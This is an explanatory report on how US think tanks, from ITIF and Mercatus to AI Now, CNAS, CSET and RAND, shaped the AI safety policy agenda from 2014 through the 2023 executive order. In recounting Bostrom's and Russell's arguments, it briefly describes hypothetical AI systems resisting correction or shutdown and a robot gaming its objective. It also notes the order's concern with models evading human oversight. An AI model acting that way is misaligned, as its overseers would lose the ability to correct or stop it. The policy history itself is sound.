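# Think Tanks Across the Political Spectrum and the AI Safety Policy Agenda in the United States

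## What think tanks do and how they differ over AI risk

A think tank is an organisation that produces policy research and recommendations and tries to get government to use them. The United States has several hundred, from the Brookings Institution, founded in 1916, to groups created in the past few years to work only on artificial intelligence. Since about 2014, a growing number have argued over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what Congress, the president and the states should do about it.

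Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them or by the developer's revenue. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. Fear of losing control centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The debate also concerns preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Preemption matters because several states have moved faster on AI than Congress has.

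### Think tanks and their neighbours

No one controls which organisations call themselves think tanks. Those that use the label include consultancies, university centres, foundations and advocacy organisations, according to On Think Tanks' *How have we defined which organisations to include?*. A widely used definition from the University of Pennsylvania, in TTCSP's *Global Go To Think Tank Index Reports*, includes bodies with ties to parties, governments, interest groups or corporations. Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, defined a think tank more strictly, as an independent nonprofit that speaks for no interest group and relies mainly on expertise and ideas to win support and influence policy. Using that definition, Rich counted 306 think tanks in 1996, up from fewer than 70 in 1970, after removing 625 university centres from a published directory.

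An advocacy group campaigns or lobbies for particular policies, and it usually gets its influence from something other than its research. Rich's example is AARP, the association for older Americans, which publishes studies but has legislators' attention because millions of its members vote. A think tank has no such constituency, so it depends on people believing its work and thinking it independent of its funders. A lobbying firm takes its position from a paying client. Scholars at a university centre advance by publishing for other scholars, so they have less reason to seek Congress's attention. In early 2002, while Congress was debating welfare reform, the *Washington Post* mentioned four think tanks a total of twelve times on the subject, and four universities with well-known welfare scholars a total of twice. This is a crude measure, as Rich acknowledges.

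In practice, think tanks overlap with universities and advocacy groups. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is part of Georgetown University but does the work of a think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes research alongside its campaigns.

Tax law distinguishes between types of nonprofit, and most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that in return these charities must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of their activities. By default, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judges whether lobbying is substantial from all the circumstances, including the hours staff and volunteers spend on it.

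A charity can choose a numerical limit instead. The scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* allows lobbying worth 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes, falling in steps to 5 per cent of spending above $1.5 million, with a total cap of $1 million. A think tank that spends $10 million a year could therefore spend $650,000 of it on lobbying, while one that spends $100 million could spend $1 million, or 1 per cent. Spending above the limit is taxed at 25 per cent, and a charity that repeatedly exceeds it by a wide margin can lose its exemption. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that under 2 per cent of eligible charities had chosen this test.

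The rules are less restrictive than these figures suggest because they define lobbying narrowly. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, either by contacting legislators or by urging the public to contact them. It generally excludes testimony that a committee has officially requested, nonpartisan research, discussion of broad issues that avoids specific bills, and contact with executive agencies about anything other than legislation. The last exception is important for AI because it lets a think tank press the White House over an executive order, or the Commerce Department over a rule on chip exports, without using any of its lobbying allowance.

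The IRS lets social welfare organisations, which fall under section 501(c)(4), lobby as their sole activity. They may also campaign in elections, as long as campaigning is not their main activity. Many think tanks have a sister organisation of this type. The conservative Heritage Foundation has Heritage Action, and the progressive Center for American Progress has its own Action Fund. Neither type of nonprofit generally has to name its large donors publicly.

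### How an idea reaches the agenda

Agenda setting is the process by which policymakers come to take a problem and some possible solutions seriously. The best-known account, by the political scientist John Kingdon, describes three streams of activity that run more or less separately. In the problem stream, a disaster, a striking statistic or a failing programme leads people to think government should fix a condition they had put up with. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often years before anybody wants them, and drop those that are unworkable, too expensive or out of step with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. Occasionally the streams meet and a "policy window" opens, and somebody then has to connect a ready solution to the current problem.

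*Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells Kingdon's own first example, the creation of health maintenance organisations in the early 1970s. The cost of Medicare and Medicaid was a constant concern. The head of a policy group had come across the idea of private, competing health insurers, and that idea was available when the policy window opened.

Something similar seems to have happened with AI in 2026. Autonomous cyberattacks gave Congress a problem to address as midterm elections approached, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Proposals for national safety requirements already existed, and in September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress to make such requirements mandatory. A think tank that has already drafted a bill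 is better placed to influence Congress at such a moment than one that has only warned of the risks.

Earlier federal documents support this. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020. Officials mentioned ethics constantly, but most of their concrete proposals concerned research funding, access to data, skilled workers and military needs. They addressed privacy more fully than inequality. Schiff tentatively suggests that this was because privacy appeared to have a technical fix, while remedies for inequality met resistance over values.

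Kingdon described researchers as somewhat removed from the political fight, slowly changing the climate of ideas and leaving others to use their findings. Rich thinks this is out of date. By 2002, think tank staff were holding press conferences and issuing rival briefs timed to the vote on welfare, and many of them had settled on their conclusions in advance. Rich's description fits think tanks' work on AI better, judging by the channels they use.

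A report puts an argument and a recommendation on record, where a legislator's aide can find them. Testimony lets its author address the committee that may write the law. A model bill saves legislators drafting work, which matters most in state legislatures with small staffs. Researchers who take government jobs bring their proposals with them and may end up writing the policy themselves. A commissioned poll shows politicians whether a position is safe with voters, although whoever pays for it can influence the questions. A joint letter shows how broad the support for a demand is. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, gathered over 30,000 signatures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the angry criticism the letter also drew from researchers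 who thought it neglected the harm that AI companies were already doing.

On most subjects, think tanks cite their own political side more than the other. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among 231 think tanks from 1998 to 2021. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. Right-leaning think tanks cited their own side a little more than twice as often as they cited the left. Congressional committees drew more on left-leaning sources under Democratic control and more on right-leaning ones under Republican control. Documents that cited scientific research were less insular, mainly because both sides cited non-ideological institutions such as RAND. Citations between the two sides contributed little to the difference.

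If AI follows this pattern, an idea that starts on one side will more often reach the other through the centre than directly. But the data cover every policy subject and stop in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that citations do not capture lobbying, private briefings and the movement of staff. These channels are among the most important for AI.

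### The main camps

Six loose camps produce most of the think tank work on AI risk. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen cautions that a person's camp is a poor guide to their exact beliefs.

Safety-focused groups put catastrophic risk first. Many receive money from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the starkest position, which *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares with two rival manifestos. MIRI's staff argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity, either on purpose or as a side effect. They want governments to agree on a means of halting development, an "off switch". The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy have worked more on domestic law, including testing and safety frameworks (developers'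 published plans for finding and reducing severe risks from their models). The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* argues that federal hesitation on technology leads to foreign rules and then to Californian ones, as it did with data privacy.

Free-market groups such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute worry more about premature regulation than about the models. Writers at the R Street Institute take as their guide the internet policy of the 1990s, when Congress declined to solve every hypothetical problem in advance and there were no "50 different state Computer Control Commissions" to hold innovators back. They therefore favour a light national framework that preempts conflicting state rules. Free-market and safety-focused groups disagree largely about the burden of proof, and specifically about whether government should wait for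 a harm to appear or whether some harms would be too large to wait for. Accelerationists go further and treat regulation itself as the threat. They are mostly investors and founders, the best known being Marc Andreessen, and Oldenburg and Papyshev note that formal organisations are less common among them.

The Institute for Family Studies and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, which are socially conservative, worry about how AI affects children, families and human relationships. Chatbots that act as companions to minors are a leading example. Both think tanks favour child-safety duties and legal liability for companies, and they tend to want states to remain free to legislate.

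Progressive groups also distrust the companies, for different reasons. The AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Center for American Progress concentrate on corporate power, workers, discrimination and surveillance. They look to civil rights, labour and competition law, and DAIR's researchers add that communities should be able to refuse a harmful system altogether. Some progressives think talk of extinction helps the industry. Bristow and colleagues describe the argument that such talk makes the product sound powerful, attracts investors, and steers regulators towards burdensome rules that only large firms can afford. Even if all of this is true, the warnings could still be correct.

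China hawks, at places such as the Hudson Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, fear most that China will match or overtake the United States in AI and use it for military advantage. They want tight limits on sales of advanced chips, which puts them at odds with part of the industry. A commentator in UnHerd (2025) complained that the chip maker Nvidia had lobbied against export controls and that Meta continued to release its models openly despite reports that China's military used them.

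Centrist institutions are the hardest to identify with a single fear about AI, because Brookings, RAND and the Niskanen Center employ people who disagree about catastrophic risk. They tend to worry that government lacks the knowledge and staff to handle AI well, and to prefer standards, testing and measured legislation over either halting AI development or leaving it unregulated.

### Where left and right fail to sort them

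Many of these groups do not fit on a single line from left to right. Bristow and colleagues point out that both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* distinguishes three camps among conservatives alone. A conservative quoted in The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* describes pro-family, populist and national security conservatives as allies against the accelerationists, and estimates that they make up at least 80 per cent of President Trump's base. That is a participant's guess, and a large base does not guarantee access. Humans First, an advocacy group, says it represents that base, but a source quoted in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) said that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

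Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) describes a Democratic Party torn between a populist message about workers and technology billionaires and one friendlier to innovation. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has been looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance.

Two other questions account for much of the disagreement: how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and whether to trust federal agencies, the states, the companies, or some international body with the power to prevent it. Safety-focused groups and China hawks, for instance, can both support government control over advanced chips but disagree about whether to cooperate with Beijing. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) points out that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with the country that hawks want to cut off.

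Party matters more once bills come to a vote. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* links Democratic control, younger populations and sound state finances to AI lawmaking. In *Making AI policy*, Matt Grossmann reports that a political scientist he interviewed for the Niskanen Center's podcast found that partisan alignment helps explain where states pass consumer protection laws on AI instead of laws to promote the industry. The left-right divide may therefore be more useful for predicting which legislatures will act than which think tanks will agree.

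### Agreement without shared reasons

Groups this far apart can still back the same law. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a practical measure without resolving their deeper disagreement. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea from constitutional law to AI policy. They recommend such agreements where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical need is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a successful example. For AI, they suggest rules on military uses and measures against disinformation, among other things. People worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones could support these for different reasons.

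Think tanks with different concerns could support the same rule, such as a requirement that frontier developers report serious incidents to the government. A safety-focused group might want early warning of models that escape control, a progressive group a check on corporate secrecy, and a China hawk a way to learn of stolen models. A social conservative might join if harm to children counted as an incident. They wouldn't have to agree about superintelligence, but they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and their different priorities would divide them on that definition.

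Stix and Maas foresaw this kind of trouble. An agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it can be brittle, because nobody knows in advance which new question will break it. It can also end a discussion that might have led to a better policy. They consider it worst to agree on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which hides the conflict and commits nobody to anything. They propose tying the agreement to a specific measure, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

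*Both parties agree on AI, just not why*, by the consultancy Penta Group, describes a case of partial agreement between the parties. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, agree that data centres should disclose their energy use, but not on what regulation should follow.

Another reason for caution in applying the idea to American politics is that parties and their allied think tanks compete for office and money, and sometimes gain by refusing a deal they could accept. Stix and Maas instead had in mind two groups of scholars who both wanted responsible AI policy and mostly misjudged how far apart they were.

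### What counts as evidence of influence

Think tanks exaggerate their influence to impress donors, and their opponents exaggerate it because they like to blame policy on hidden influence. Rich, drawing on other political scientists, notes that ideas are also harder to observe than votes or money, and that politicians may adopt an idea only to justify a decision they have already made. Four kinds of evidence, which vary in strength, help in assessing think tanks' influence.

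Shared wording is the most concrete evidence that a think tank influenced a law. If an unusual definition, number or list of duties appears in a think tank's proposal and then in a statute, somebody probably copied it. Common phrases are weak evidence, and even an unusual one may have come into both texts from an earlier bill or a company's policy.

Officials can describe influence that a bill's wording doesn't show, such as a private briefing that changed a sponsor's mind. But they also have reasons to flatter allies and leave out lobbyists. Their accounts are more credible when they have nothing to gain from them or when an opponent confirms them.

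Timing is mainly useful for ruling out claims that a report influenced a law, since a report published after drafting ended did not shape the draft. In a busy year dozens of reports come before any law, so an earlier publication date shows only that a report may have had some influence.

It is hardest to show that the result would not have happened without the think tank. If companies, governors and voters were already pushing the same way, a think tank may have supplied the text of a law without being the reason it passed. The best evidence is a close decision, or a provision that nobody else was asking for. Influence is even harder to show when a bill is defeated, because a group that helped to stop it leaves no wording in the law. The case then rests on which votes changed and what the people who changed them have been willing to admit.

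## The first think tank arguments over AI catastrophe, 2014 to 2019

Before 2014, the idea that AI could lead to catastrophe circulated mainly among philosophers, a few computer scientists and small institutes such as MIRI. That year Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and a group that included the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute to work on large-scale risks from technology. Within eighteen months, a Washington think tank had included such warnings in a public vote on the year's worst anti-technology ideas.

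Brundage's mostly favourable review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, sets out the two claims on which Bostrom's case rests. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system could have goals that differ from people's. The second is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping one's goals unchanged, are useful for nearly any final goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and compete with people for resources. Bostrom added that once AI could do AI research it might improve very quickly, and that a single project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world.

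The Future of Life Institute turned this into a request that mainstream researchers could sign. It held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and released an open letter soon afterwards. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January, although the institute's page for it now carries an October date. More than 70 people signed at first, and the total had passed 8,000 by the time the institute compiled its list of prominent names. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, several university department heads, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang. On 15 January Elon Musk, another signatory, promised $10 million for research grants.

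The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". It proposes no law and does not mention extinction. The accompanying agenda, published under the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), begins with jobs, self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. Only in its second half does it discuss systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. It argues that a more than negligible chance of such systems being built justifies a modest research budget, just as a homeowner buys insurance without thinking a fire likely.

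### ITIF and the Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) describes itself as nonpartisan and promotes innovation and productivity. Like free-market groups, it opposes most early regulation of technology, but it wants the government to spend more on research. On 30 June 2015 it held a debate on superintelligence. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Nate Soares of MIRI. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), its president, Robert Atkinson, agreed at the debate that work on safety precautions should already be under way. But he objected to "doomsday scenarios", which he thought might dry up research funding or cause a backlash.

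By December the tone was harsher. ITIF's annual Luddite Award, named after the English machine-breakers, goes to what it considers the year's worst obstruction of technology. On 21 December ITIF (2015) published ten nominees, including "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against autonomous weapons, and states that had banned red light cameras. On 19 January ITIF (2016) announced that the AI "alarmists" had won with 27 per cent of an open public vote. Atkinson accused Musk and Stephen Hawking of "feverish hand-wringing", but conceded that neither was personally a Luddite. In the nominees' report, as quoted by Gizmodo, Atkinson argued that full autonomy was "more like a century than a decade" away, and that the campaign could leave money only for controlling AI.

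Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda and that investment in the field had grown during two years of public argument about its dangers, citing examples such as the billion dollars announced for OpenAI, part of it from Musk. They had the stronger argument on funding, because ITIF, in announcing the award, named no grant or programme that anyone had cut out of fear, though two years of growth could not rule out a later backlash.

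### Atkinson's five myths

ITIF set out its full case in June 2016. *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future* (Atkinson, 2016) argued against fears that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, spread bias, and exterminate humanity.

Atkinson argued that AI systems are narrow and seldom replace a whole occupation. When they save labour, the savings return as lower prices or higher wages, and the extra spending creates jobs elsewhere. He argued that existing privacy laws cover personal data whichever system analyses it. He conceded that training data can be prejudiced but held that most systems are less biased than the people they replace. He also accepted that people might lose some skills to automation, as most have lost the ability to ride a horse, but argued that the machines would make fewer errors overall, because otherwise nobody would use them.

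That last step matters most, because the reply on extinction depends on it too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Progress is slower than the alarmists suppose. Chips are improving less quickly, and there has been little advance outside deep learning.
2. Minds and machines are so different that even major advances are highly unlikely to produce human-level intelligence.
3. If somebody did build such a machine, people would still control it, because nobody would build one that was not largely safe.
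4. Government should therefore deal with risks if and when they arise, which Atkinson calls the innovation principle, and not slow the technology in advance.

The claim about pace does not rebut Bostrom, who had not predicted that superintelligence was near. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050 and 90 per cent odds by 2070, and Bostrom thought those answers put too little weight on later dates, as MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) points out. MIRI wanted to start early because making AI safe might take longer than making it capable. Learning that general AI was 200 years off would be no comfort if safe general AI was 250 years off. Atkinson's forecast has also held up poorly, because deep learning, the one area where the report allowed for rapid progress, was enough to produce the general-purpose models that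 legislators now call frontier AI.

Atkinson's doubt that machines could ever match people was respectable in 2016, and several AI researchers shared it. But it supports the conclusion only if it is close to certainty. Russell and colleagues had already answered such doubts with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

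Atkinson also inaccurately described the fear as one of machines that "decide they are better off without humans". Eighteen months earlier, MIRI had published a reply to this reading, addressed to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Atkinson quotes and thanks for advice. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, Russell explains that the worry is about competence. A system without malice or consciousness could still do harm by pursuing exactly the objective its designers gave it, if they left out something they cared about. The agenda behind the open letter gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its load and cleans it up again.

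*5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of the report for HuffPost, contains a plainer mistake. Atkinson quotes Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland without children" and explains that nobody is there to benefit "because the AI would first kill us all". But the passage, which a book review at Slate Star Codex Abridged quotes at length, describes an advanced society full of intelligent structures, none of them conscious. Bostrom does discuss extinction elsewhere, but here Atkinson mistakes an argument about consciousness for one about extinction.

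The dispute is about control. Companies have good reason to want machines that do as they are told, and markets discipline unsafe products through trial and error. Customers notice a fault, sue or go elsewhere, and the maker fixes it. But Bostrom and Russell had described a system that would appear to work, would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, and might leave no chance of a second attempt. The reply that nobody would build an unsafe machine assumes that builders can recognise one beforehand, and how to do so was the research problem the letter's signatories wanted funded. The innovation principle is limited in the same way, because it suits harms that can be put right afterwards.

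Brundage's review collects several better objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread across so many people and firms that no single project could race ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the open letter, thought that growing complexity might stop machines well short of superintelligence. Both objections challenge Bostrom's idea of a sudden takeoff, which Atkinson's summary does not address.

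Despite their hostility, the two sides recommended some of the same things. Atkinson ends his report by asking government to pay for research that would make AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent", which is close to what the signatories wanted. They differed over whether to say publicly why the research was needed. Atkinson's fear that such talk would lead to calls for a slowdown had some basis. Bostrom's book includes the principle that society should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", and the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause eight years after its first letter.

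### Bias, labour and corporate power

Atkinson timed the HuffPost article for a White House meeting in July 2016 on the social and economic effects of AI. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google led the meeting, which grew into the AI Now Institute. They launched the institute at New York University on 15 November 2017.

Crawford had explained the difference in emphasis in the *New York Times* the month before the meeting. Crawford wrote that the wealthy men who worried about a superintelligent predator had little else to fear from AI, while it was already harming people who faced discrimination. The institute's founding programme followed from this view. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) lists four areas of work: labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. "Safety" here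 meant errors in systems that hospitals or power grids were already using. The report's first recommendation was that public agencies responsible for areas such as criminal justice and welfare should stop using "black box" systems that outsiders could not examine.

Corporate power, which was not one of the four areas, became central in the next year's report. AI Now's researchers described a widening gap between the companies that profited from AI and the people it harmed, and called for whistleblower protections and limits on trade secrecy. Their analysis exposes a weakness in Atkinson's market argument that the superintelligence debate had not addressed. An employer may keep a biased hiring system because the people it harms are rejected applicants, not customers.

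Free-market writers noticed early that discrimination and inequality were the concerns with political force. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell, 2017), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, reviewed the comments that the White House had invited on AI in 2016. Thierer and his colleagues had expected job losses to dominate, but discrimination and inequality lay behind the most restrictive proposals, including ethics bodies to oversee algorithms. The paper recommended "permissionless innovation", meaning that developers may try things by default unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. That exception could in principle admit an argument about catastrophe, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever makes it.

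ITIF's two groups of opponents, safety researchers and AI Now, did not work together. Both thought that companies would not fix every problem on their own, but each tended to see the other's subject as a distraction or a lesser concern, and they were competing for the same attention.

### AI as a security question

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a centrist defence think tank that former officials founded in 2007, first took up AI through its work on weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), its analyst Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, considered what happens when a weapon that selects its own targets fails. Unlike a soldier, who can stop after making a mistake, a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software would have the same flaw.

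Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, took the idea further for CNAS in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that military superiority is not the same as security, because countries racing to adopt AI and other complex technologies make accidents and loss of control more likely for everyone. He said the United States should plan for these dangers with its rivals as well as its allies. His argument required no opinion about superintelligence, and defence officials already listened to CNAS. CNAS was also publishing work on China's military use of AI, which many readers took as a reason to adopt AI faster.

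Georgetown University announced the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in February 2019, with a founding grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' advanced research office. CSET said it would give policymakers nonpartisan analysis of how new technologies affect security, starting with AI and advanced computing, and train people to work in the field. The grant, the first of several, came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy reasoned that governments would probably become more involved in AI as it grew more powerful, and that the outcome would depend on how well informed they were.

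The funder's interest in catastrophe was therefore public, but CSET did not emphasize it. Its early researchers studied talent, investment, China's capabilities and the supply of advanced chips, which later became subject to export controls. A congressional aide could use that work without having heard of Bostrom, but might also use it to argue for an arms race.

### What had reached Congress

The debate was shifting by 12 December 2017, when Castro (2017) presented *Digital Decision-Making* to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of ITIF. Castro dismissed human extinction in a few lines, as a fear that depends on general AI being "feasible, imminent, and uncontrollable". The testimony included whole sections rebutting concerns about bias and job losses, because senators were likely to ask about them. The "much more pressing concern", Castro said, was that the United States might lose its economic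 and military lead, and the testimony cited China's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Security was the first of these concerns to produce a law. In August 2018 Congress used the annual defence act to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who co-chaired CNAS's task force on AI, became its vice-chair. Work's two posts are good evidence that CNAS had access, but only weak evidence that it caused the law. Representative Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill for such a commission in March 2018, before the task force had time to report, and China's plan alone gave Congress enough reason to act.

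The progressive case had reached Congress by 2019. In April, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies check their automated systems for bias and threats to privacy, but the bill did not pass. Whittaker testified to the House science committee in June.

No statute or major bill addressed the risk of losing control to a superintelligent system. Congress had come closest when it instructed the new commission to consider the risks of military AI, including the danger that it would escalate a conflict.

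## Think tank staff inside government and the AI plans of 2023 and 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that dealt with the risk of losing control of AI. It lists "evasion of human control or oversight" among the abilities that make a model dangerous (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his AI Action Plan, published that July, kept more of the safety work than the revocation had suggested.

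People from think tanks helped write both Biden's 2023 AI order and Trump's 2025 AI plan. Analysts at RAND, a large research organisation with roots in defence, supplied material for the order. Dean Ball, who came from the free-market Mercatus Center, was the main staff writer of the plan.

### The Horizon fellowship

When ChatGPT drew Congress's attention to AI, few congressional offices employed anyone who understood the technology. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, offered them staff whose salaries they would not have to pay. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Good Ventures later became another major donor. Horizon gives its fellows ten weeks of part-time training and helps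 them find a host office, where they work full-time for one or two years. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay people while they work in government.

By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three chief allies on AI legislation. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and three federal departments, and at RAND and CSET.

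Critics thought one donor's network was steering Congress towards distant risks. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that legislators would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might legislate on AI once and then stop paying attention, so anything it left out could wait for years. Both also expected licensing to protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial ties to Open Philanthropy or its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought no fellow should work on a subject in which the fellow's funder had a policy interest.

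Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active role in selecting or placing the fellows. He also disputed that safety rules favour large companies. He argued that a rule that applies only to frontier models puts costs on the companies rich enough to build them, not on start-ups.

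Zwetsloot's point about screening is not fully convincing, because in August 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Levine's argument is stronger for a duty to report than for a licence, because a start-up building its first frontier model would need a permission that its established rivals already held.

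The placements seem to span both parties and more than one cause. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that the Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

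The critics had good evidence of access, but much less evidence that it changed what Congress did. Congress passed no licensing law. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from RAND's Jeff Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", but this suggests he was already worried.

### The 10^26 reporting rule

Biden issued the order without waiting for Congress, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large general-purpose models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or automatically find and exploit software flaws, even if their developers had added safeguards against misuse.

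Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria. Companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, several times more than any earlier system had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

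A company over the threshold had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm.

Until official guidance on testing was ready, the company had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication.

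Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they were training anything. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of the maximum, so the order covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month.

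The rule gave the government information but no power to stop a training run or delay a release, so a company could report that its model had a dangerous ability and release the model the next day.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department tried to make the reporting duty permanent through a proposed regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have told the bureau every quarter what they planned for the next six months and then answered its questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

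### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was the founding director of CSET and then worked on technology and security in Biden's White House until 2022. While there, he recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House before joining RAND, so when RAND advised on the order, it was advising former colleagues of both men. RAND was also receiving money from Open Philanthropy for work on AI, to spend at Matheny's discretion.

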